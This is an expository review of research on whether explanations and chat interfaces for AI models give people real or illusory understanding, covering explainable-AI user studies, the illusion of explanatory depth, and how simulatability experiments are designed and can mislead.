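# Do conversational explanations of AI models produce real understanding or an illusion of it?

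## What does it mean to understand an AI model, and what would an illusion of understanding be?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who build the models, use them or are affected by their decisions. Most of its methods produce a chart, a set of scores or a sentence that a person reads once. More recently, developers have added chat interfaces to these methods, so that people can ask why a model gave an answer and then ask follow-up questions.

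*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank's model rejects her, and the bank tells her that a balance of $14,000 would get her the loan. Suppose the bank also gives her a chat window where she can ask which facts counted most against her, or whether a higher salary would have worked instead. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, built a chat window like this for people applying for a higher credit-card limit. A language model reads the question and picks one of a fixed set of explanation methods. Ordinary code then runs that method on the decision model, and the result appears in the chat.

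After ten minutes of conversational explanation, the applicant may well feel that she understands the bank's model, whether or not she does. Anyone with access to the model can check by asking her to predict its decisions about applicants she has not seen.

### What the conversation is about

The loan case involves two systems, a model that makes the decision and a chatbot that explains it. The chatbot can be wrong about the decision even when the decision was good. The chatbot in *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise answered free-form questions about how a separate image classifier had reached its labels.

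A language model can also explain its own answers, which is called self-explanation. Suppose the bank gives the application to a language model, which answers "reject" and, when the applicant asks why, writes that her savings are low for someone with her income. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, distinguish a self-explanation's plausibility (how convincing it looks to a person) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process behind the answer). They doubt that self-explanations are faithful, partly because a language model writes the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no separate access to that process. Self-explanations can still be informative, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that other language models predict a model's behaviour better after reading them.

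People also talk with chatbots about the subject matter itself, such as how interest compounds or what a credit score is. Someone could learn a good deal about lending from that conversation and be no better at predicting the bank's model. So the question of whether a person understands *the model* arises only in the two earlier cases, the separate chatbot and the self-explaining language model. Research on subject-matter conversations is relevant to that question only by analogy.

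### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to one prediction. For the loan applicant, it might show a large negative score for her balance, a small positive one for her income and a score near zero for her age. SHAP and LIME are common methods for computing these scores. LIME fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the complex model's behaviour on inputs similar to the case being explained, then takes the scores from the simple model.

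A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 would have received a loan if they had earned £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had particular values, and would have returned a different score *p′* if those variables had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the counterfactual changes as little as possible. Such explanations are attractive because a bank can give them without revealing, or even knowing, how the model works inside.

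Attributions and counterfactuals both come from a computation on the model. Behind a self-explanation there is no such computation, only the language model's text.

An explanation's scope is the set of conclusions it can support, and it is usually narrower than it looks. In Günther and colleagues' example, the applicant plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also succeed and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She may also assume that the bank would give people much like her the same advice. The counterfactual supports none of these assumptions, so she may be wrong about the model even though the explanation is true and she read it correctly. The paper demonstrates this with a random forest, a popular kind of model for tabular data, whose decisions violate all three assumptions.

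Xuan and colleagues observed this in interviews with nine people. Participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When they wanted information it did not show, they often filled the gap with an assumption about how the explanation worked, without noticing.

### Functional and structural understanding

Understanding a system can mean being able to predict and use it, or knowing how it works inside. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) calls these functional and structural understanding, terms taken from Kulesza and co-workers. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction between "enabledness", or knowing how, and "comprehension", or knowing that, each of which can range from shallow to deep. One example is a short program that prints the song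 about 99 bottles. Changing it to start at 77 takes only shallow know-how, but fixing the line that reads "1 bottles" takes some grasp of how the loop works, so the two forms depend on each other at the deep end.

When experimenters test understanding at all, rather than asking people to rate it, they mostly test functional understanding because, according to Mindlin and colleagues, it is easier to measure. The experimenter asks people to predict the model's output, then runs the model and compares. There is no comparable way to check structural knowledge. It is also unclear what a lay person could know about the structure of a modern network, since Wachter and colleagues point out that its internal state may consist of millions of interacting variables. The loan applicant probably doesn't need structural knowledge anyway, because she wants to know what to change or whether to contest the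 decision.

One weakness of the functional test is that people can predict a model fairly well from common sense, without having learned anything about it. Mindlin and colleagues therefore had participants make predictions before they saw any explanation, to check that the groups started at the same level. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *Why We Care About Understanding* that competence is succeeding at a task, while understanding is having a mental model of how the parts of a domain depend on one another. They think we value understanding because it is a sign of competence that will hold up in unfamiliar conditions. Correct predictions about ordinary applicants are weak evidence of such competence, so the test has to include cases where habit and common sense give the wrong answer.

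### Perceived and tested understanding

Perceived understanding is how well a person says they understand the model, usually on a rating scale. Tested understanding is how well they answer questions about the model that have checkable answers. Many studies measure only perceived understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from explanation methods, with and without accompanying text written by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. The researchers did not test how well participants understood the model, so the gain could reflect better understanding, a more comfortable reading experience, or both.

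Experiments that measure both quantities have found nearly every combination.

- Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, gave 120 people explanations of three image classifiers that had produced identical labels, and asked which classifier would be most accurate on new images. Half of them then chatted with what they took to be a dialogue system, in fact a human expert at a keyboard. Both their self-rated comprehension and their choices improved. The other half read about the explanations on their own and improved on neither.
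- Mindlin and colleagues asked lay people to predict a model's classifications of income. Those who had picked questions in a chat window predicted better than those who had read the answers in a report, but did not rate their understanding significantly differently.
- He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared a button-driven chat with a dashboard in a loan task and found no significant difference on either measure.

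The clearest example of people rating their understanding highly but testing poorly comes from conversations about subject matter. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 people study with differently designed chatbots. With the standard design, participants reported high understanding but learned the least.

| | Better on the test | No better on the test |
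|---|---|---|
| **Higher self-rating** | Conversation with a hidden human expert (Zhang and colleagues (2023)) | Standard chatbot, on subject matter (Eleftheriou and colleagues) |
| **No higher self-rating** | Choosing questions in a chat window, against a report (Mindlin and colleagues) | Button-driven chat, against a dashboard (He and colleagues) |

The studies in the table made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the same people before and after, while the other three compared separate groups. The studies also used different tests. He and colleagues asked participants which three features were decisive for *their own* decision and scored how well those matched the model's SHAP ranking, but a person might know quite well what drives a model and still prefer to weigh other things. The table shows that all four outcomes can occur, but not how often each does.

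A conversation can increase both a person's understanding and their illusion of understanding, so the question shouldn't force a choice between the two. An illusion of understanding is the amount by which perceived understanding exceeds tested understanding. Suppose a person predicts 12 of 20 decisions correctly before a conversation and guesses that the score was 14. Afterwards, the person gets 14 right and guesses 18. The person has learned something, but the overestimate has also doubled, from two to four. To detect this, an experimenter has to measure perceived and tested understanding in the same units, because nobody can subtract a percentage of correct predictions from a 4 on a five-point scale. Psychologists have studied a related gap for everyday objects, called the illusion of explanatory depth, which is the tendency to believe that one understands how something works in more detail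 than one does.

### Why failures matter most

Suppose a loan officer works with a model that correctly judges 70 of every 100 applicants, as the model in He and colleagues' loan task did. If the officer has learned only to expect the model to be right, that expectation will hold 70 times, but the officer will never have a reason to overrule the model, so the joint result stays at 70. If the officer can identify 10 of the 30 errors while wrongly overruling 2 good decisions, the result rises to 78. The officer can improve on the model only in cases where it is wrong. In the actual experiment, participants saw the model's advice before settling their answers and were right 64.5% of the time on average, which is worse than if they had simply copied it. People can lose accuracy by accepting wrong outputs (overreliance) or by rejecting right ones.

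Predicting a model's outputs, which researchers measure as simulatability, is also a somewhat different skill from predicting when it will be wrong. The officer might know that the model turns down nearly everyone with a small balance and still not know which of those people would have repaid. Predicting the model's errors takes knowledge of borrowers as well as of the model. An explanation of the model can help only with the model, and a good score on predicting outputs can hide a lack of knowledge about borrowers.

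### Why people expected dialogue to help, and why others expected harm

The case for dialogue starts from how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that everyday explanation is social, because the explainer fits it to what the listener seems to believe. It is also selective, because people want one or two causes and not the full list, and contrastive, because they ask why one thing happened *rather than another*. The loan applicant may want to know why the bank rejected her rather than a colleague on the same salary, or why it rejected her this year rather than last. A static page may answer the wrong question. Miller draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that an explanation resolves a puzzle by closing a gap in the listener's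 knowledge. In a conversation, the listener can show where that gap is. Zhang and colleagues (2023) add that experts are bad at estimating what lay people know, so an explanation written in advance will usually fail to fill the gap.

This argument is reasonable, but it applies to chatbots only under two conditions. First, the listener must know what to ask, and an applicant who assumes that any balance above $14,000 is enough has no reason to ask whether that is true. Second, the explainer must follow what the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quality, which forbids saying what one believes is false or lacks evidence for. Hilton's model rests on the assumption that a cooperative speaker does this, but whether a language model does is an open question.

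Those who expected harm were thinking of the evidence on persuasion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer, and could then change their answers. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Conversation was also substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer. The questions covered subjects such as physics and logic, not the workings of a model, so applying the results to explanations is an inference. It is still a worrying one, because the applicant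 at the chat window, like the participants without feedback, isn't told whether her picture of the bank's model is right. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite similar findings for self-explanations, which people often find persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

Both expectations could be correct. A chatbot might correct the applicant's misunderstanding about her balance and, in the same confident tone, tell her something false about her age. Her test score would rise, but perhaps by less than her confidence.

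## Why do people overrate their understanding, and do AI explanations make them do so?

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002) and devised the experiment that psychologists still use to show it. People rate how well they understand an everyday thing, try to explain it, and then rate their understanding again.

### The original experiment

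*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of memory and the illusion, describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how the item works. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. People rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before.

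Wilson and Marsh (2024) replicated the drop in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, with a scale and instructions based on those of the 2002 study. They gave 69 students a list of twelve household devices and asked each student to explain six. The students' average rating of their understanding across all twelve fell from 4.12 to 3.40, or from just above the middle of the scale to somewhat below it. The drop is clear, but the students still rated their understanding well above the bottom of the scale.

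Rozenblit and Keil found no such illusion for procedures and a much smaller one for facts and narratives, as Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) report in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. People who say they know how to cook pasta or what the capital of a country is are mostly right. If people overrated all their knowledge, their ratings should have dropped for these as well, so Rozenblit and Keil concluded that something about causal mechanisms in particular misleads people.

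*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for why people overrate their understanding. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. They can name the main parts of a device and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. They also find it hard to say what a complete explanation would contain, whereas someone trying to name a capital city can tell whether a name has come to mind. Finally, most people rarely have to explain a mechanism, so they have few chances to discover that they can't.

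Later psychologists added a social cause. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes experiments in which people claimed to understand made-up phenomena better if they were told that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends this idea to search engines and AI, because people may treat information they can easily look up as their own knowledge. If so, a chat window might make a loan applicant feel she understands more before she has asked it anything.

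Another, less interesting explanation is that people misread the first question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A participant might first rate how well they can *use* a zipper and, after writing about it, rate how well they can explain its mechanism. The rating would then fall because the participant had switched from rating functional understanding to rating structural understanding, even though both ratings were accurate.

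### A specific gap or general humility?

The usual interpretation of the drop in ratings is that people try to explain a zipper, notice gaps in their knowledge of zippers and correct their rating. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested whether the correction is specific to the thing people tried to explain. Participants rated their understanding of six things, tried to explain one of them and then re-rated all six. In the second and third experiments, a separate group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The instructions in those two experiments also defined "understanding" as being able to give the full causal chain, which should have prevented the misreading described above.

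Average fall in self-rated understanding, on a seven-point scale:

| Experiment | The thing explained | The five other things | All six, after copying a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: six devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | (no such group) |
| 2: six devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3: devices, nature, economics | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

After people tried to explain one thing, their ratings of how well they understood other things fell at least as much as their ratings of the thing they had explained. In the third experiment, this held across quite different subjects. For example, trying to explain a zipper lowered people's ratings of how well they understood snow. Participants who explained how a speedometer works rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher afterward, but their understanding of everything else lower.

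Ratings also fell among people who had only copied a text. Meyers and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including the known tendency of people to give higher first answers on self-report scales than later ones. In the second experiment, this accounts for about half of the drop. In the third, it accounts for most of the drop in ratings for the thing explained (0.15 of 0.21), so very little of that drop could reflect people discovering a particular gap in their understanding.

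Wilson objects that these participants re-rated everything on one page, which may have encouraged them to make their ratings consistent. In Wilson and Marsh's replication, students re-rated devices one at a time, and their ratings still fell more for the devices they had not explained. But those devices always came last, after each student had struggled through six explanations.

Some of the drop in ratings does seem to be specific to the device explained. Wilson and Marsh found that the quality of a student's explanation affected how far the rating fell for that device, but not for the others. In earlier work from the same laboratory, people whose explanations contained fewer causal links lowered their ratings more. This would be expected if people were reacting to what they had failed to write.

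The drop in ratings probably combines a specific correction, general humility, and the effect of answering the same question twice. The general humility seems to last, since Wilson reports that the lower ratings partly persisted for a week and extended to devices that had not appeared in the first session. A person who lowers their rating after failing to explain a loan model may therefore not have learned anything about their knowledge of that model. Researchers could easily check this by also having them re-rate their understanding of something unrelated, such as a zipper.

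### The illusion with explanations of a model

In the original experiment, people rated knowledge they already had, and the expert's explanation came near the end. But people who use AI explanations have just read one, and *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding right after an explanation.

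Chromik and colleagues tested this with AI explanations, which they say nobody had yet done systematically. Participants played private lenders on a website where people apply for loans. A random forest predicted each applicant's risk of default from seven facts about them. The explanation was a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell coloured by its SHAP value, red if that fact raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants could load another 16 requests, or make up an applicant and see the prediction, but they could not ask questions in words.

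The researchers expected people to overrate their understanding for two reasons. People would generalise from the few cases they had looked at, and they would mistake knowing which facts the model used for knowing how it combined them. SHAP gives each fact a single score per case, even when that fact's effect depends on the others.

Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part in a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part on their own. The crowd workers first spent five minutes looking at the predictions without explanations. Everyone then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model made its predictions, and took an eight-question test. In six questions, they estimated the predicted risk of a new applicant, in bands of 20 percentage points. In the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the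 highest or lowest risk. At the end, participants saw how many of their answers matched the model's and the explanations for those cases. They rated their understanding after each stage, on a scale where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the facts and 7 meant also knowing how the facts interact.

| Average self-rating (1 to 7) after ... | Moderated (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
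| seeing predictions only | (stage omitted) | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing out how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between seeing the explanations and the end of the study, 63% of the moderated participants and 72% of the crowd workers lowered their ratings of their own understanding. Writing lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group. Those participants also spent longer on it, an average of 10.9 minutes compared with 6.7, and Chromik and colleagues infer that explaining something to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people who make the effort. That is plausible, though the two groups also came from different populations. Taking the test did not significantly lower ratings in either group, and most crowd workers lowered theirs only when they saw their scores.

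Those scores were poor, at 2.85 out of 8 in the moderated group and 2.66 among the crowd workers, where guessing would give 1.86. But the test was strict, and an answer of "41–60%" counted as wrong for an applicant the model put at 68%. The crowd workers' answers were on average only 1.22 bands off, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so they had learned something about the model or worked out some of the answers from common sense.

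Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest how the overestimates arose. One said that credit history determined the prediction regardless of anything else, then loaded more cases and found an exception. Others remembered rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, but missed that another factor, such as gender, had also affected the prediction. They understood the individual explanations but had trouble judging how typical each one was.

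The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. Everyone saw the explanations, so we don't know how people's ratings would have changed without them. Everyone also received a test score, and someone who learns they got three out of eight will probably lower their rating even if the first rating was fair. Answering the same question again is a less likely cause, since the crowd workers' ratings barely moved over three rounds before the scores appeared.

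The crowd workers rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any explanations. If their final rating of 3.64 was accurate, they were already overrating themselves by 0.69. Their rating rose by another 0.42 after the explanations, but they may have learned enough to justify that increase. Without a test at the first stage, it's impossible to tell from the data whether they did.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

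People can also overrate their understanding by misjudging what an explanation covers. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this with 200 participants and four kinds of explanation: the structure of the model itself, a picture of which inputs lead to which decision, a counterfactual, and a ranking of the features by importance. They used only simple models whose workings anyone can inspect (logistic regression and decision trees), so the explanations were true and any false belief had to come from the reader.

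For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and another about something it left open. For instance, a counterfactual may show the loan applicant that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. A reader can easily get the impression that her balance affected the model's decision more than her income did, but the counterfactual doesn't show this.

For all four kinds of explanation, participants did better on what the explanations conveyed than on what they left open. Feature importance and the picture of decisions were the easiest to understand, but people also read too much into them most often. Counterfactuals and model structure were harder to understand but misled fewer people. Each kind of explanation came with its own statements, so some of these differences may reflect how tricky particular statements were.

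The confidence ratings are more worrying. Participants who were right about what the explanations conveyed were more confident than those who were wrong, but on questions the explanations left open, those who over-read an explanation were more confident than those who noticed its limits. This may be partly natural, since noticing that an explanation leaves a question open is a reason to feel unsure. Even so, a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have gone beyond what the explanation supports. This fits the later interviews for the Explanation Navigator, in which people filled gaps with assumptions without noticing.

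### Two ways to measure the illusion

Chromik and colleagues, like the psychologists before them, measured the illusion as a *drop*, which is how far people's ratings of their own understanding fall after they have to explain something or take a test. The alternative is to measure a *gap*, which is how far perceived understanding exceeds tested understanding at one moment.

The drop is easy to measure because it uses the same scale twice and needs no correct answers. But without correct answers, it can't show whether the second rating is any more accurate than the first. Suppose the loan applicant rates her understanding at 5, fails to explain the model and lowers her rating to 3, when 4 would have been accurate. The drop is two points, although she had overrated herself by only one and now underrates herself by one. General humility and repeated questioning can also enlarge the drop.

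Wilson discusses another rival explanation, regression to the mean. Extreme measurements tend to be followed by less extreme ones, because chance helped to make them extreme. People who first chose a 7 will therefore often choose a lower number next time, and people who first chose a 1 will often choose a higher one, so over a whole group these changes should roughly cancel. Regression alone can't explain why a group's average falls from 4.12 to 3.40. It becomes a serious problem if a researcher picks out the people with high first ratings and reports how much their ratings fell.

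The gap between people's self-ratings and their test scores is closer to what "illusion" means, but measuring it requires matching scales, and Chromik and colleagues had a self-rating out of 7 and a test score out of 8. Researchers sometimes convert such scores to standard units, which express how far each person is from the group's average. This shows who is more overconfident than others, but not whether the group as a whole is overconfident, because the conversion sets both averages to zero. Asking people to guess how many answers they got right solves this problem, though the result still depends on the test. With bands of 50 percentage points instead of 20, the same crowd workers would probably have scored much better and appeared less overconfident.

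Regression to the mean also affects the gap. If everyone in a group can predict 12 of 20 decisions on average, and everyone guesses 12, some will still score 9 and others 15 by luck. The low scorers will seem to overestimate themselves by three and the high scorers to underestimate themselves by three, although nobody has misjudged their ability. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, regression explains some of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves, but researchers still debate how much. The average gap across a whole group is therefore more trustworthy than the gap among its worst performers.

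### Do explanations cause the illusion?

He and colleagues used the illusion of explanatory depth to interpret their loan experiment, and it is a natural explanation whenever people trust a model they can't predict. But people can overrate their understanding of a model before anyone explains it to them, as the crowd workers' first ratings suggest. An explanation that fails to reduce this overestimate is disappointing, but one that increases it does harm.

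To tell these apart, researchers need a group that spends the same time with the model's decisions but gets no explanations. Suppose two randomly assigned groups both start out predicting 11 of 20 decisions correctly and guessing that they got 13. Afterwards, the group without explanations gets 12 right and guesses 14, so it still overestimates its score by two. If the group with explanations gets 13 right and guesses 15, people have learned something from the explanations and overestimate their score by the same amount as before. If they get 13 right but guess 17, they have learned just as much, but the explanations have also doubled their overestimate. Self-ratings could drop after the test in either case.

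Another group could receive explanations without useful content. Xuan and colleagues note that other researchers have used such explanations to study trust. If they raised people's guesses as much as real explanations did, the feeling of having been given an explanation would be enough to produce the effect.

The mistakes people make can also suggest what caused them. An applicant who has seen the counterfactual about her balance may confidently predict that the bank will accept anyone with more than $14,000. If people who have seen only the bank's decisions rarely make that prediction, the belief must have come from the explanation.

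## How can we measure whether an explanation helps someone predict a model?

Most research on explanation methods doesn't test them on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned something like a "user evaluation" or a "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and only 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested a method on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss a paper that mentions only a "user study". Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which included an evaluation with users. Many of the 128 studies only asked participants whether the output was explainable, which measures perceived understanding at best.

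### The two simulation tests

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of testing. In the most convincing and expensive tests, experts use the explanations in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Cheaper tests give lay people a simplified task. The cheapest tests involve no people and score explanations by a formula, which makes sense mainly when earlier experiments with people support the formula.

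Two of their simplified tasks became the standard tests of simulatability. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A forward test might ask the loan applicant whether the bank's model will accept her neighbour. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and says what change to the input would produce a different output. This test would ask the applicant what change to her own application would have got it accepted.

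Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned these proposals into a protocol that other researchers have since adopted. In their version of the counterfactual test, the experimenter edits the input and the participant predicts the model's output for the edited version. This is easier to run at scale than asking participants to invent their own edits.

Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were right 81% and 83% of the time. The forward test had four stages:

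1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's prediction.
2. Without access to the examples, they predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, which now came with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output again, on the same inputs as in stage 2.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw the original input, its correct answer and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output on an edited version of the input. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction.

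Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. Two were existing methods, LIME and Anchors. Anchors gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. The third kind showed a similar known case, the fourth showed a series of edits that would flip the prediction, and the fifth combined the other four.

### Calculating the explanation effect

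The explanation effect is the accuracy of people's predictions with explanations minus their accuracy without them. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, restate Hase and Bansal's results for the income model as 70.7% without explanations, 81.9% with LIME and 75.8% with Anchors. The effects are therefore as follows:

| | Accuracy | Explanation effect | 95% confidence interval of the effect |
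|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70.7% | | |
| LIME | 81.9% | 81.9 − 70.7 = 11.2 points | 2.4 to 20.1 |
| Anchors | 75.8% | 75.8 − 70.7 = 5.1 points | −3.6 to 13.6 |

In Hase and Bansal's original tables, the margins for LIME and Anchors apply to the *change* in accuracy, as in the last column above. LIME's interval excludes zero, so it probably helped, though by anything from a couple of points to 20. Anchors may have helped or done slight harm. Chen and colleagues print margins of ±6.9, ±8.8 and ±8.5 points beside the accuracies, so readers may take all three as margins on the accuracies themselves, see overlapping ranges and conclude that LIME made no clear difference.

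Even the LIME result is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues label these figures "forward simulation", but the figures combine the forward and counterfactual tests. In the forward tests alone, with both models included, LIME's effect was 5.7 points with a margin of 9.1, which is compatible with no effect. LIME's effect on the film reviews was also only 1.0 point. Hase and Bansal tested five explanations on two models, and of those ten comparisons, only LIME on the income model reached statistical significance. If no explanation had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time.

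One of the failures suggests why explanations may not help. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchors explained this with the rule that sentences containing "bittersweet" are labelled positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Because the rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", it couldn't help anyone predict the label for the new one.

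Participants couldn't tell which explanations were helping them. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did", but these ratings did not predict whether they got the corresponding counterfactual question right. On the income model, the combined explanations received the second-highest average rating, 5.10, but had an effect of 0.3 points.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on the question people are asked about the model. Chen and colleagues gave groups of 20 people different explanations and asked whether a model's output would rise if a feature increased. People with LIME were right 69% of the time, compared with 49% without explanations and 41% with SHAP. When the task was to spot that someone had trained the model on faulty data, the order reversed, with 67% for SHAP and 48% for LIME. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*,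 Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and likewise found that the usefulness of each attribution method varied widely between scenarios.

Chen and colleagues trained a simple machine-learning program on the same material that participants would see, to find out in advance which explanations contain the information needed for a task. In the income task, the program reached 94% accuracy after 16 examples with LIME, and 82% without explanations. Participants with LIME reached 82%. The two tests weren't identical, but the gap between the program and the participants with LIME suggests that the explanations contained useful information that people failed to extract.

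### What can distort the effect

The subtraction is valid only if the explanations are the only difference in how the two scores were obtained, and if only knowledge of the model can raise the scores. Experiments can fail to meet these conditions in several ways.

An explanation can reveal the answer to the test. LIME's output includes a predicted probability, so a participant who sees it next to a test input can read off the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that tested people on the same inputs they had explained. Researchers can avoid this problem by explaining some inputs and testing people on others. If explanations have to be present during the test, they should not reveal the output. For instance, they could mark where in the input to look without indicating what to conclude.

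Participants may also predict the correct answer instead of the model's answer. Someone who can always tell a positive review from a negative one will match an 81%-accurate model on 81% of reviews without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which lowers this person's score to 50%. Because the model is wrong far more often in this test than in ordinary use, the scores are useful for comparing explanations but don't estimate how accurately people would predict the model day to day. Participants also don't have to say which outputs are wrong, which would require a second prediction, scored separately.

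Instructions alone may not solve this problem. Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023), in *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, asked 241 people at a university to predict how a model would sort reviews of chocolate bars into normal and irrelevant ones. They repeatedly reminded participants to predict the model's answers and not to use their own standards, but suspected that some used their own standards anyway. Another solution is to choose a task in which people have little idea of the correct answer.

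An explanation may also improve predictions because it contains information about the task. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had one language model predict another's answer to a question about a passage, with and without seeing that model's explanation of its answer to an earlier question. When the explanation was the step-by-step reasoning of a Llama model, the share of predictions that exactly matched the answer rose by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning also improved predictions of different models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so most of the gain seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer questions about it. Researchers can estimate this part of the gain by giving some participants an explanation from a different model. It is not yet known how closely the results would match those of human predictors.

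Practice can also raise scores. Hase and Bansal write that any improvement in their forward test is "attributable only to the addition of explanations", but by the last stage participants had also studied the examples twice and already seen every test input. The remedy is again a comparison group without explanations, which would go through all four stages. If this group improves from 70% to 74% while the group with explanations improves from 70% to 80%, the explanations account for six of the ten points. Practice probably doesn't account for the whole LIME result, since people who saw the combined explanations also repeated the income test and hardly improved.

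Test inputs can also be too close to the examples. If the loan applicant has studied a rejected applicant with $4,000 in the bank, she can predict the decision on a nearly identical applicant with $4,100 by copying the answer. In a forward test, researchers can choose new inputs that differ from the examples in the features the model relies on, and report accuracy separately for similar and dissimilar inputs. In a counterfactual test, the edited input is necessarily a near copy of the original. Hase and Bansal chose edits that changed the model's prediction half the time, so a participant who always answers "same as before" scores 50%.

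Finally, the test can be too easy. If people predict 95% of outputs correctly without explanations, even a perfect explanation can add only five points. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues' participants started at 70% to 76% accuracy, and some reviews were so ambiguous that a perfect score may have been impossible. The three kinds of explanation changed accuracy by −3.4, −0.5 and +0.4 points on average, while individual changes had a standard deviation of about 13 points. The explanations may have been useless, or the test may have left too little room for improvement. A pilot study can prevent this problem by finding inputs on which people without explanations do better than guessing but still make many mistakes.

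Some measures for language models' self-explanations treat the predictor's starting accuracy differently. Normalized simulatability gain divides the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement that was possible. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines simulation precision, which uses no baseline, as the share of correct predictions among the cases where the explanation implies an answer.

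### Letting people experiment with the model

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 fixed examples, which some found difficult. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) instead let participants edit an input as often as they liked within three minutes and immediately see the model's new prediction and its confidence. This let them check their guesses about the model, which is one of the main things people hope to get from a conversation, although the test didn't include one.

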